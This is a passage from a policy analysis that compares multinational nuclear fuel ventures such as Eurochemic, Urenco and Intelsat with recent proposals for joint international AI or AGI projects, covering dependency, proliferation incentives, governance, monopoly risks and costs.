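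Other proposals at first contained similar conditions. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, dropped its condition in March 2009. Distrust persisted, and in June 2009 several members of the IAEA's board blocked plans for two reserves of reactor fuel, one owned by the IAEA and one kept by Russia at Angarsk, although neither plan required customers to give up any right to enrich uranium. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that no arrangement that "smacks of inequality or dependency" would ever get started. The board had approved both reserves by the end of 2010.

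A few governments have promised a single powerful partner that they will not make nuclear fuel. The United Arab Emirates did so in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and Taiwan later made a similar promise, according to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*. In return they received access to American nuclear trade, but no share in an enrichment plant. Both also rely heavily on the United States for their security, which probably mattered more than anything in the nuclear agreements.

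These cases show that governments can agree in writing to give up enrichment. They provide little evidence about joint ownership, because neither agreement included it. They also suggest that *B* can matter more than *V*, since a country may accept depending on others for fuel as part of a relationship it values for other reasons. A joint venture among middle-sized states would have much less to offer in these other areas than the United States does.

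### Does nuclear help lead to weapons programmes?

Even if an offer persuades governments to join, the help they receive may make it easier for them to build a bomb. Political scientists have looked for this effect in the history of nuclear exports.

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) compiled data on transfers of sensitive nuclear materials and technology and found that they helped to explain which states acquired nuclear weapons. States that were better able to make the weapons, through foreign help or their own industry, were more likely to do so. Kroenig's definition of sensitive help covers weapon designs, weapon-grade material and fuel-cycle facilities, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*. A joint plant that taught every member to enrich uranium or separate plutonium would be close to this kind of help, much closer than a plant that gave its members only reactor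 fuel.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found in a statistical analysis that even training nuclear scientists or supplying research and power reactors made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear help is "proliferation-proof". If so, keeping centrifuge designs from members would reduce the danger but not remove it, because their staff would still gain general nuclear experience. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied in the same journal in *Correspondence* (2010).

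It is hard to establish whether civilian nuclear help leads to weapons programmes or the other way round. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help, so help and weapons programmes could occur together even if the help changed nothing. Exporters also choose their customers. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found very little support for the idea that norms and non-proliferation explain who helps whom. Statistical controls can account for some of these differences between countries, but not for unrecorded intentions to build a bomb.

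Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted both seeking and acquiring weapons as proliferation and reached a more reassuring conclusion. Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also has political effects that work against proliferation. Foreign governments watch such a country more closely and are more likely to discover a weapons programme. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel and equipment.

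The findings conflict less than they seem to. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so the risk for an average country is low. If civilian help tripled a risk of 1 per cent, the effect would be large in Fuhrmann's sense, but 97 per cent of the countries that received help would still not build a bomb. The founders of a joint plant have to judge which members might be among the other 3 per cent.

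None of these studies tests joint ownership directly. Fuhrmann's data cover agreements between two governments, and the five multinational ventures are too few and too different for a useful statistical comparison. But in designing a joint venture, Kroenig's results are a reason to withhold the sensitive technology, and Miller's argument is a reason to keep members dependent on supplies their partners can cut off. A state that notices this dependence will want a better guarantee before it joins.

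### Dependency or weakness in AI

Fear of being cut off is now a strong motive in AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and industry that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent.

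In their view, bridge powers must choose between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the supplier can copy their data, raise its prices, withhold its best systems or threaten to cut them off. If they avoid foreign models, their companies and armed forces may fall further and further behind. Abecassis and colleagues compare four ways out:

| Strategy | Main advantage | Main drawback |
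|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Close to the frontier at low initial cost | The supplier can restrict or end access |
| Adopt open models | Cheap, with less dependence | Behind the frontier, and governments may stop future releases |
| Support a national company | Some national control | Expensive, duplicates work and stays behind the frontier |
| Form a multinational partnership | Shared costs, guaranteed access and joint control | Members must pool enough money, chips and talent to keep up |

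The drawback in the last row comes from their discussion of costs, since their own comparison gives the partnership top marks throughout.

In June 2026 the American government showed that the danger of dependency was real. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts that the AI company Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, Washington ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restrictions, but any foreign government that had assumed *r* was close to 1 for American models now had a reason to lower its estimate.

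A partnership would face the same danger. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that all four strategies need enough computing power, which in practice means American-designed chips. If a partnership has a 90 per cent chance of getting its chips each year and a 90 per cent chance that its members will honour their agreement, and the two are independent, its supply is only 81 per cent reliable. That may still be better than importing closed models, but members would partly replace their dependence on American models with dependence on American chips.

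*V* is just as uncertain, because it depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or cheap alternatives. A reliable share is worth most if the gap is large and progress is fast. Governments considering a joint venture would have to commit billions before knowing whether either condition would hold.

Some countries may get better terms by bargaining alone. Winter-Levy advises middle powers to seek positions in the AI supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, by the economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), criticises a related idea, that Europe should offer American companies permits, cheap energy and tax breaks for data centres in return for access to their models. Caffarra expects such deals to deepen Europe's dependence. A data centre in Europe helps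 its host in a dispute only if the host can run it without the American company, which also controls the model.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) and the blueprint both argue that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that such countries can keep a real choice if they act together. Neither argument depends on countries giving anything up. The blueprint offers members cheap guaranteed access, economic growth, stronger armed forces and more influence over international rules, without making them promise to end their national programmes. Like the European nuclear ventures, the partnership would add a new producer of the technology and rely on members losing interest in having their own.

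### What "good standing" would be worth

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a much more explicit bargain in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States and eight allies would found a joint project to build it, and other countries could buy shares. Members would promise not to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project unless the project approved the training and could check that the models would not meaningfully automate AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved.

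Countries could also benefit without joining. A non-member would be "in good standing" if it had verifiably not tried to train a model above the threshold without permission and had not carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It would receive:

- cheap but restricted access to the project's models over the internet
- the right to trade in AI-related products
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty
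- part of the project's profits

Countries that lost good standing would lose all of this, and the members would shut them out of AI-related trade. The offer therefore rewards restraint with access and profits, and penalises national programmes with exclusion from trade. The promise about sovereignty addresses the security motive, which no nuclear fuel guarantee could satisfy. It would also be the hardest promise to enforce against a project whose AI was far more capable than anyone else's.

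MacAskill would reserve 10 per cent of the shares for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. If 190 countries qualified and the project were worth $10 trillion, a country of 1 million people would hold shares worth about $2.7 billion, or $2,700 per person. A country of 80 million would hold about $7.5 billion, or $94 per person. The smallest countries, which are the least able to build a frontier model, would gain the most per person. For a country the size of Germany, continued access to the models and to trade would matter far more than the shares.

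Access is also the benefit the project could most easily withdraw. The members would decide by a two-thirds vote who was in good standing, and no decision could pass without the United States, which would hold 52 per cent of the votes. In the nuclear case, the IAEA group expected possible partners to insist on "a neutral and fair process" for deciding whether a country had kept its commitments. Given what happened in June 2026, a bridge power would probably want the same.

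The British government has proposed an international agreement without any such exchange. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he named it the "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts: people must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers must disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

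Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. He did not offer computing time, access to models or a share in a common laboratory, and he did not ask countries to give up national programmes. An agreement on these terms would set rules for existing programmes, and countries might accept it more readily because it requires less of them. But a government that fears being cut off would feel no safer about going without its own model.

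### Whose restraint is worth paying for

The countries that are easiest to attract may be those whose promises to give up a national programme matter least. Suppose a bridge power has only a 20 per cent chance of reaching the frontier alone, success is worth 100 points and the attempt costs 50. A national programme then has an expected value of minus 30, so almost any joint offer is better. But this country was unlikely to build a frontier model anyway, so its promise removes little danger.

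A country that already leads has less reason to join, because it has the technology, has paid for much of it and would lose its lead by sharing. MacAskill proposes offering the United States control, with just over half of the votes, half of the data centres, and help from its allies with money, talent and chips. This might persuade Washington, but it would also make the other members doubt that their supply was secure. The founders would have to find terms that make joining more valuable to the leader without lowering *r* too far for everyone else.

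The terms would also need regular revision. In the earlier example, the government that feared being cut off joined at 80 per cent reliability because joining was worth 85 and building only 70. If better algorithms cut the cost of a national programme from 20 points to 2, building would be worth 88, and it would do better to leave. Scheinman expected members of a nuclear venture to give up national programmes only for as long as they were satisfied with the venture. Members of an AI venture might reconsider every year.

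## Choosing the form of the venture

Governments that agree on a bargain still have to decide what to set up. They could sign contracts with companies that already have the technology, buy into one of those companies, or build something new together. The IAEA group sorted nuclear arrangements into the same three types, and each has a counterpart among the AI proposals.

### Guarantee, conversion or new construction

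The group compared each type with a national plant under existing safeguards. The table summarizes the main points from the group's lists for enrichment and reprocessing, and the last column gives the AI counterpart.

| Type | Advantages | Drawbacks | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply guarantee without shared ownership | Spreads no know-how; involves few parties and no new owner; relies on a working market | Someone must pay for idle reserve capacity; the suppliers' countries may be too alike politically; private firms' promises may not be credible | Guaranteed access to a company's models |
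| Conversion of a national plant into a joint one | Needs no new plant; pools expertise; can bring safeguards to plants that had none | Existing owners have rights; international management is difficult; know-how may spread | Foreign shareholding in an existing laboratory |
| Construction of a new joint plant | Members watch one another; large plants are cheaper per unit; inspectors have fewer sites to cover | More people may learn the technology; the plant may not be competitive; members may quarrel over management and long-term costs | A new joint laboratory or cluster |

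A supply guarantee takes effect only when an ordinary contract fails for political reasons. In the simplest version, enrichment companies promise to stand in for one another. In a stronger version, several governments buy a claim on the companies' capacity. In the broadest, the IAEA acts as guarantor, with back-up agreements that oblige supplier countries to deliver. A broader guarantee is more reassuring but involves more governments. The IAEA's 35-member board would have to approve any guarantee the agency gave.

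An AI company could similarly promise a foreign government continued access to its models, and a second company could agree to step in if the first one failed. But the group noted that a supplier's guarantee is backed, at most, by the supplier's own government. When Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, a second American company would have been subject to the same government. A useful back-up supplier would need to be in another jurisdiction and have a comparable model and enough spare chips to serve a whole country at short notice. Even so, a guarantee is the quickest of the three types to arrange, and it may be enough for a country that could manage with a weaker model for a few months.

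Conversion creates a new international company that takes over a working plant and competes in the existing market. The group expected most conversions to follow Eurodif, in which the host kept control of the technology and operations. The Angarsk centre, set up two years after the group reported, is close to this type. Customers of a single converted plant would still depend on one host, so the group thought several countries with different politics would need to convert plants.

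A new joint plant makes sense only if customers need more capacity, and in 2005 they did not. This is much less of an obstacle for AI, because developers want more chips than manufacturers can supply. The founders would still have to choose between two kinds of joint plant. The group thought Urenco's model, in which the partners share technology, suited partners that had each developed their own, and Eurodif's was better when most had not. Bridge powers, which have AI talent but no frontier laboratory, fall in between.

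The group wanted governments to introduce these arrangements gradually, starting with better commercial contracts and international guarantees, then voluntary conversion of existing plants, and finally new joint plants. Most of the AI proposals start with a new joint project, which is the hardest of the three steps to set up.

### Foreign shares in an AI company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) sets out an AI version of the second type. One or more companies would build AGI under the laws of their host country, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy shares. Bostrom's most detailed example is an American company called AGI Corp. All its shares would earn profits, but they would carry anything from one vote to 1,000. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent for any one country. Cooperating governments would help the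 company get well ahead, for instance by subsidising it and restricting its competitors' access to chips. The United States would promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

This form is attractive mainly because much of it already exists. Alphabet and Meta are listed companies, investors understand property law, and nobody has to negotiate a treaty first. A full takeover by governments would be much harder. Belfield expects that buying the leading American companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and that seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition.

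Bostrom also argues that open shareholding is fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. An American project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, while world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. This shows only that shareholding is more equal than ownership by a single country, and both distributions are extremely unequal.

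Shares do little for a government that fears being cut off, because they bring profits and some votes but no right to use the models. Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict exports of its best AI and that China, for example, might run its own project even if it owned a large stake. He claims only that a stake could make rivals somewhat less eager to race, and might persuade them to stop if racing became obviously dangerous. In the earlier inequality, shares increase *B*, the side benefits, but leave *r*, the reliability of supply, unchanged. Founders could improve the offer by attaching a supply contract to each large shareholding. This would make it more like Eurodif, whose investors were entitled to enriched uranium as well as profits.

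### The Intelsat precedent

The most detailed historical model for a new joint AI project is Intelsat, which the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and manage a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States could have built the system alone. It was well ahead in the technology, and Comsat, a private company Congress had created for the purpose, had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed.

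Washington wanted partners because it was losing the space race and hoped for a quick success, and because it wanted to win over developing countries in the Cold War. The likely alternative was a private network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would have used satellites in lower orbits. Those satellites needed expensive ground stations, and the network would mainly have served rich countries. The joint project let the American government choose satellites in high, fixed positions, which poorer countries could use with simpler equipment.

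Members of Intelsat invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they received:

- satellite communications
- a return on their investment
- contracts in proportion to their investment, if their companies' price and quality were competitive
- free access to inventions and technical data

Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to develop the satellites. The United States had most of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions.

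Intelsat took only two years to set up after Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962. It launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969. The United States had kept the negotiations small and left out the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delays. It also offered temporary terms. The allies accepted American control at first because the United States promised to renegotiate later, when they expected to be in a stronger position. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, reduced American voting power and gradually removed Comsat as manager.

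The temporary terms also ruled out separate regional systems. The permanent agreement still referred to a single global system, but included a procedure for setting up others. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Regional systems such as the European Eutelsat took some of its business in the 1980s, and optical-fibre cables took more in the 1990s. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

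This history is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share an important technology even when its partners cannot force it to. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised that they lacked the technology. In AI, American allies have more to bargain with, because they control essential steps in chip production. Forethought expects this to get the allies better terms, but possibly to slow negotiations.

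Intelsat is weaker evidence on whether a joint venture can hold a capability back. Its members received the technical data freely, and some of them later ran competing systems. The shared data may not have caused this. The founders had little reason to worry either way, because a competing network threatened Intelsat's income, not anyone's safety. Armed forces also kept their own classified satellites outside the venture. Forethought accepts that AI's greater military value will make the United States less willing to share, and suggests giving full technical access only to a small group of founders.

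### Designs for a joint AI project

MacAskill's Forethought proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", describes a project founded by nine countries. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to chip production. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member. Large companies could buy non-voting shares. Like Intelsat, the project would hire existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the technical work. It would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as those they would otherwise attempt. The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree permanent terms within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

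Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, based mainly on the Joint Strike Fighter, a warplane programme with one lead contractor and subcontractors from several participating countries. The American government would have the final say, and allies could object or leave. In a pilot project, members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would build a bigger cluster with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years. Members could use the models over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country.

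Belfield ranks the allied partnership against a private project and a national one. The partnership comes first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. It comes second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and the feasibility ranking could matter more than all the others, because the partnership can deliver its benefits only if governments start it.

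The bridge powers' partnership that Abecassis and colleagues describe would exclude the United States and China. It would have a few core research centres and spread some of its computing among the members, which could contribute money, chips, data or staff. The founders would decide later whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them, and that choice would largely determine whether the partnership passed the non-proliferation test. Abecassis and colleagues also expect that several governments with different interests would find it harder than one government to withhold a technology. They count this as an advantage, but it could be a serious drawback if the capability were dangerous.

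The comparison of strategies is adapted from *An Airbus for AI*, a 2025 paper by the Public AI Network. The title refers to the aircraft maker that France, Germany and Spain developed together to compete with the American companies that led the market. An AI venture on this model would aim to give its members their own supplier without restricting anyone else.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, prefers the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members jointly pay for particle accelerators. A small but growing coalition of companies and countries would go through four overlapping stages:

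1. They develop and build highly secure chips and data centres. Companies might share the site's power supply and guards but keep separate chips.
2. They test one another's models, pool safety research and agree on a plan for building more capable AI.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and secret methods to train AI well beyond human ability.
4. They share the benefits with the world, for instance through limited access to the best models and wider access to weaker ones.

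Brundage puts security first because thieves could otherwise steal whatever the partners achieved together. Starting with security would also let the partners find out whether they can cooperate before revealing their most valuable methods. But Brundage leaves open who would own the project, how it would make money and whether it would do military work, which are among the questions most likely to divide governments.

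An older proposal is stricter than any of these. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a global moratorium on everyone else. They described this goal but did not try to show that governments would accept it.

The table compares the five more recent designs.

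| Design | Members | Owner | Exclusive? | What members share | Who builds the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then other countries and companies | Members, according to investment | Yes, above a training limit | Costs, profits and control | Companies under contract |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The United States, allies and companies | Governments and private partners | Not at first, perhaps later | Costs, chips and access to models | Private companies with government support |
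| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | Bridge powers | For the founders to decide | No | Money, chips, data, staff and licences | Joint research centres |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Investors from any country | Shareholders | Works with one company or several | Profits and votes | The company itself |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | A growing group of companies and countries | Undecided | Aims for a very large lead | Security and safety work, then computing and methods | Combined teams from existing laboratories |

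### A monopoly or another competitor

These designs differ most in how they treat frontier training elsewhere. Bridge powers could join their partnership and still support national laboratories, whereas members of MacAskill's project would have to stop frontier training outside it. The IAEA group expected a similar promise from countries that joined a voluntary nuclear plant. The Multinational AGI Consortium would forbid all frontier training outside the consortium, even in countries that had never joined.

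A joint venture that forbids nothing may make an AI race worse. Suppose the leading laboratory is 12 months ahead of its closest rival. If it finds a dangerous fault in its new model, it can spend almost a year fixing the fault and still be first. But if a new joint venture gets to within three months of the leader, the laboratory has less than three months to fix the fault and stay first, even if everyone in the venture is careful and well-meaning.

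Abecassis and colleagues reply that their partnership would not have to lead or match American spending. It would concentrate on reliable AI, for which they see unmet demand in high-value industries, and on new methods that need less computing power. Its safety record could attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of private companies, and other laboratories might improve their practices to compete for these researchers.

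This reply is most convincing if the partnership stays some way behind the frontier. But members want models clearly better than the free alternatives, so the better the partnership serves them, the more pressure it puts on the leaders. A better defence is that the leaders are already close together. Brundage describes many companies with fairly similar capabilities. If the leader is only a month ahead of its closest rival, a joint venture three months behind takes very little of the leader's time for safety work.

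A monopoly could create that time. MacAskill thinks even the ability to pause for a few months could be extremely valuable while AI was rapidly improving itself. A single project could also delay dangerous uses, and its model weights would be easier to protect. Brundage adds that the best security engineers and safety researchers now work for competing companies, so each of them protects only one project. In a single project they could work together. If that project had a large enough lead, a smaller one could not catch up just by ignoring safety.

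But a monopoly has to stop other projects. MacAskill would rely on his training limit and trade penalties. Belfield would use the supply of chips rather than an outright ban. Manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the allied partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. When it upgraded to the next generation, the partnership could pass its old chips to licensed organisations in member countries. Private developers could still train smaller models or adapt the partnership's models, but they would have trouble reaching the frontier alone.

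Both methods work best against countries that depend on the members for chips or trade. China is the obvious problem because it already has strong AI companies and is trying to develop its own chip industry. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. An attempted monopoly might then produce one allied project and one Chinese project, each with more resources than any laboratory has today. Even with fewer competitors, neither project would necessarily have time to pause.

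Belfield answers that an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one. A single leader could plan a surprise attack in secret, but would find it much harder to get several governments and companies to agree to one. The partners would also have to tell one another when a large training run was starting and what its safety tests had found, and they could pass some of this information on to China. This is plausible, but China would also see its rivals combining their money, chips and researchers, and would probably want some way to check what the partners told it.

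A monopoly may not slow AI down either. MacAskill's project would pay for larger training runs, and he says he would accept AGI arriving sooner if its developers had more control over the process. This approach relies on the members using their lead to slow down at the dangerous moment. If they did not, the world would have reached the same danger earlier.

The nuclear experience suggests that countries would object to a ban that applied only to some of them. The IAEA group thought that a binding rule against national enrichment and reprocessing would need to cover every state and facility. States without nuclear weapons would probably also want further disarmament and a verified end to the production of uranium and plutonium for bombs. AI has no equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Article IV, so a ban would not take away an existing treaty right. But governments outside the project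 would probably still ask why its founders could build the most powerful AI and they could not.

### Who controls the only project

If the venture succeeded, whoever controlled the only frontier project could become extremely powerful. MacAskill lists this among the main reasons for doubt, along with slow bureaucracy and poor decisions. He replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, since each member fears the others and will demand limits on their power. His design includes physical and technical safeguards against an American takeover, but they would have to work against the country with most of the votes and half the data centres.

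Belfield replies that AI is already concentrated. By his count, only four or five of the largest technology companies and their partners could work at the frontier in 2024, and rising costs would exclude more. Elected governments might be better owners than a few companies, but five companies can still compete with one another, and governments can regulate all of them. Governments that owned a monopoly would partly be regulating themselves.

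Brundage wants to separate where AI is developed from who decides how people use it. One laboratory could do the work while governments and the public set limits on risk and on the AI's behaviour. The most important decisions could need approval from a wide range of people, some chosen at random. Brundage compares this to electricity companies, which often have a local monopoly but must follow public rules. The comparison works only if the regulator is stronger than the company. A government can fine or replace an electricity company, but it might not be able to do the same to a project with far more advanced AI than the government had.

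Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several should build AGI. If there are several, a company that refuses to sell a harmful product may lose the business to a competitor. A single company's refusal would have more effect, but so would its bad decisions. The better choice depends on whether harmful competition or misuse of power is the greater danger, and on how well the owners can control a single project.

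Governments may not have to settle this at the beginning. Belfield's partnership would start as one more project and try to absorb the others only after it had proved itself. Allies could also use a competitor to bargain for a place in an American project. MacAskill suggests they could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" or withhold chip-making equipment if the United States tried to go ahead alone. Belfield thinks such a threat might give them some influence, but doubts it is fully credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

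Starting open and closing later has two drawbacks. Companies and countries that expect to lose access to new chips have a reason to stockpile them and train faster while they can. Members may also refuse to close their national programmes when the time comes, especially if they have improved them in the meantime. The founders could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start on the conditions under which members must stop training at home. Intelsat's founders similarly wrote the later renegotiation into their first agreement, although this committed them only to talk again, not to give anything up.

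## Paying for the venture and keeping up with the frontier

Members of a joint AI venture would have to keep buying new chips, and before each purchase they could ask whether the money would be better spent at home. France and Germany faced a similar choice at Eurochemic, the first multinational reprocessing plant, and both left to develop their own plants.

### Thirteen countries and one small plant

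In December 1957 thirteen Western European governments signed the convention that created Eurochemic, according to the European University Institute's archive entry *European Company for the Chemical Processing of Irradiated Fuels*. The company was meant to promote peaceful nuclear energy by researching reprocessing and training specialists. At the time, Western Europe had only two modest reprocessing plants, one in Britain and one in France.

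Belgoprocess' *Eurochemic* recounts that Belgium had received privileged access to civilian nuclear knowledge from the United States in return for uranium from the Congo. To keep its lead, the Belgian government successfully applied to host the plant, next to its nuclear research centre at Mol. Construction began in 1960. The members and their private partners first set aside $21.4 million, then raised the sum to $35.75 million. Belgium, France and Germany together held more than half the shares. Companies from the member countries gained experience by building different parts of the plant.

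The plant opened in July 1966 with 378 employees of thirteen nationalities, although training and finishing work delayed regular operation until 1968. The members' reactors used fuel of different lengths and alloys, which made reprocessing harder. By 1974 the plant had processed 181.5 tonnes of natural and low-enriched uranium and separated 677 kilograms of plutonium.

Soon after the Eurochemic plant opened, France and Germany left the partnership to develop industrial reprocessing themselves. The plant could treat at most 60 tonnes of uranium a year, or about 70 according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 23 December 1975* (1976). The same decision lists plants of 800 tonnes a year at La Hague in France and Windscale in Britain, and plans for a German plant of about 1,500 tonnes. Eurochemic had less than a tenth of the capacity of the French plant and about a twentieth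 of that planned for the German one.

A small plant could not compete on price. The European Commission estimated that a plant with five times the capacity needed less than twice the capital. At full capacity, a 1,500-tonne plant could reprocess a kilogram of fuel for less than half the cost at a 300-tonne plant, and Eurochemic was much smaller than either.

Eurochemic's board decided to shut the plant at the end of June 1974. The company planned a replacement of 300 tonnes a year but never built it. For the next ten years, more than 190 employees looked after the idle plant in case it restarted. The thirteen countries later agreed on a budget to help Belgium pay for dismantling it. A joint AI cluster could leave behind debts, leases and electricity contracts, though no radioactive waste. Its founders would have to decide in advance how much of these costs a departing member must still pay.

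### Did Eurochemic fail?

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996) states that Eurochemic was originally meant to become the nucleus of a European reprocessing industry. The plant was too small for this and had to compete with its members' national projects. This account is strong evidence of failure because the agency had sponsored Eurochemic and had no obvious reason to make it look worse.

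Scheinman thinks Eurochemic fulfilled its mandate, which was to train people and try out different fuels and techniques, not to replace national plants. He therefore disagrees with people who treat its closure as proof that multinational plants do not work.

The two readings can largely be reconciled because the members wanted different things. Scheinman himself notes that some of them, especially the smaller ones, may have hoped for a single European reprocessing company on a scale they could not reach alone. France and Germany could use their experience to build large plants at home, but a country with only a few reactors could not, so it lost more when the joint plant closed. The summary of the plant's history in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *EUROCHEMIC 1956-90* also supports both readings. It describes the company's contribution as outstanding, particularly in training specialists,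 but adds that the company could not promote a joint industrial policy.

Eurochemic shows that people from thirteen countries can build and run a complicated and dangerous plant together, but it does not support the hope that members will give up national programmes once they have a joint one. Mendershausen (1978), in *International Cooperation in Nuclear Fuel Services*, reviewed all four European ventures and concluded that multinational plants were unlikely to settle the dispute over who could have enrichment and reprocessing. At the time, European governments were rejecting the American offer of nuclear supplies in return for giving up both.

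### Sharing a market without sharing a plant

In October 1971, while Eurochemic was still operating, the state-owned British and French reprocessors and a German company called KEWA agreed to create United Reprocessors. They held equal shares in a joint sales company, but each kept its own plants. The European Commission summarised their agreement:

- KEWA would not open a large plant until the British and French plants were full, which the partners expected in 1981 or 1982. It could then open one of about 1,500 tonnes a year.
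- The British and French would each stay at 800 tonnes a year unless the other partners agreed to more.
- Those two plants would at first divide most of the work equally. Once the German plant opened, they would have enough work to run at 80 per cent of capacity in its first year and 90 per cent after that.
- No partner could leave before the end of 1986.

The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition, since the partners would jointly decide investment, prices and the division of work. It gave temporary permission because it feared that governments would otherwise pay for plants that were too small or built too early. The permission would expire once the three plants had run at an average of 75 per cent of capacity for two years, or at the end of 1986, whichever came first.

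In *Multinational and International Fuel Cycle Facilities*, an appendix to a study for the American Congress, Greenwood dismissed United Reprocessors as a model because it owned no plant. But United Reprocessors limited how much capacity its members could build, which Eurochemic never attempted. An AI version would be an agreement on how large each member's clusters could be and when each member could expand, with no joint cluster. This might suit countries or companies that already have large clusters and do not want to share them. Companies would probably need an exemption from competition law for such an agreement, as the reprocessors did.

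The reprocessors accepted limits because they expected too much capacity and low prices. By the mid-1970s they expected too little capacity, and according to Scheinman their cooperation shifted towards exchanging technical information. AI developers already have too few chips, so they have no similar commercial reason to limit themselves. Governments would have to impose limits for safety reasons.

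### When the largest members can leave

Eurochemic's history suggests that joint plants are in danger when their largest members can build bigger ones alone, and much safer when no member can. Scheinman expected countries with large reactor programmes to gain little from a joint reprocessing plant, because a national one would be about as large and easier to manage. He thought a venture could survive a period of poor economics if its members believed in its long-term purpose or if national plants would cost them even more.

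Urenco is a partial exception. Its three founders each had a centrifuge design and could probably have continued alone. They stayed together, but the venture became less joint. The partners first planned to invest equally in every plant. By the mid-1970s the host country provided two-thirds of the investment, and by 1981, when Scheinman wrote, national ownership had reached 90 per cent. Letting a strong member own most of the plant on its territory may keep that member in the venture, but it leaves the other partners with less of a role in running the plant.

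A joint venture would also struggle without a strong member. Greenwood reports that the IAEA's study of regional fuel centres found early on that at least one member would have to contribute extensive know-how and provide or arrange much of the money. In an AI venture the United States could do both, but it could also leave and build a larger cluster alone. Abecassis and colleagues argue that no single bridge power could sustain a frontier programme without something like a wartime economy. If so, members of a bridge-power venture would be unlikely to leave for bigger national projects, but they would have nobody to provide the know-how and money at the start.

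Eurochemic lost its business to plants in its own member countries, whereas a bridge-power venture would compete mainly with American and Chinese companies outside it. Its members could stop paying because the joint models were no longer good enough, even if no member had an alternative of its own.

### The price of a frontier cluster

Bridge powers start far behind. The table gives the count that Abecassis and colleagues took in October 2025 from Epoch AI's database of computing clusters. It converts different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

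| Location | H100 equivalents | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 | 78% |
| China | 231,000 | 17% |
| Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom together | 79,000 | 6% |

The shares are probably more reliable than the totals. American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, enough to buy several million H100 equivalents at the prices in Europe's current plans. So many clusters may be missing from the count or may still have been under construction.

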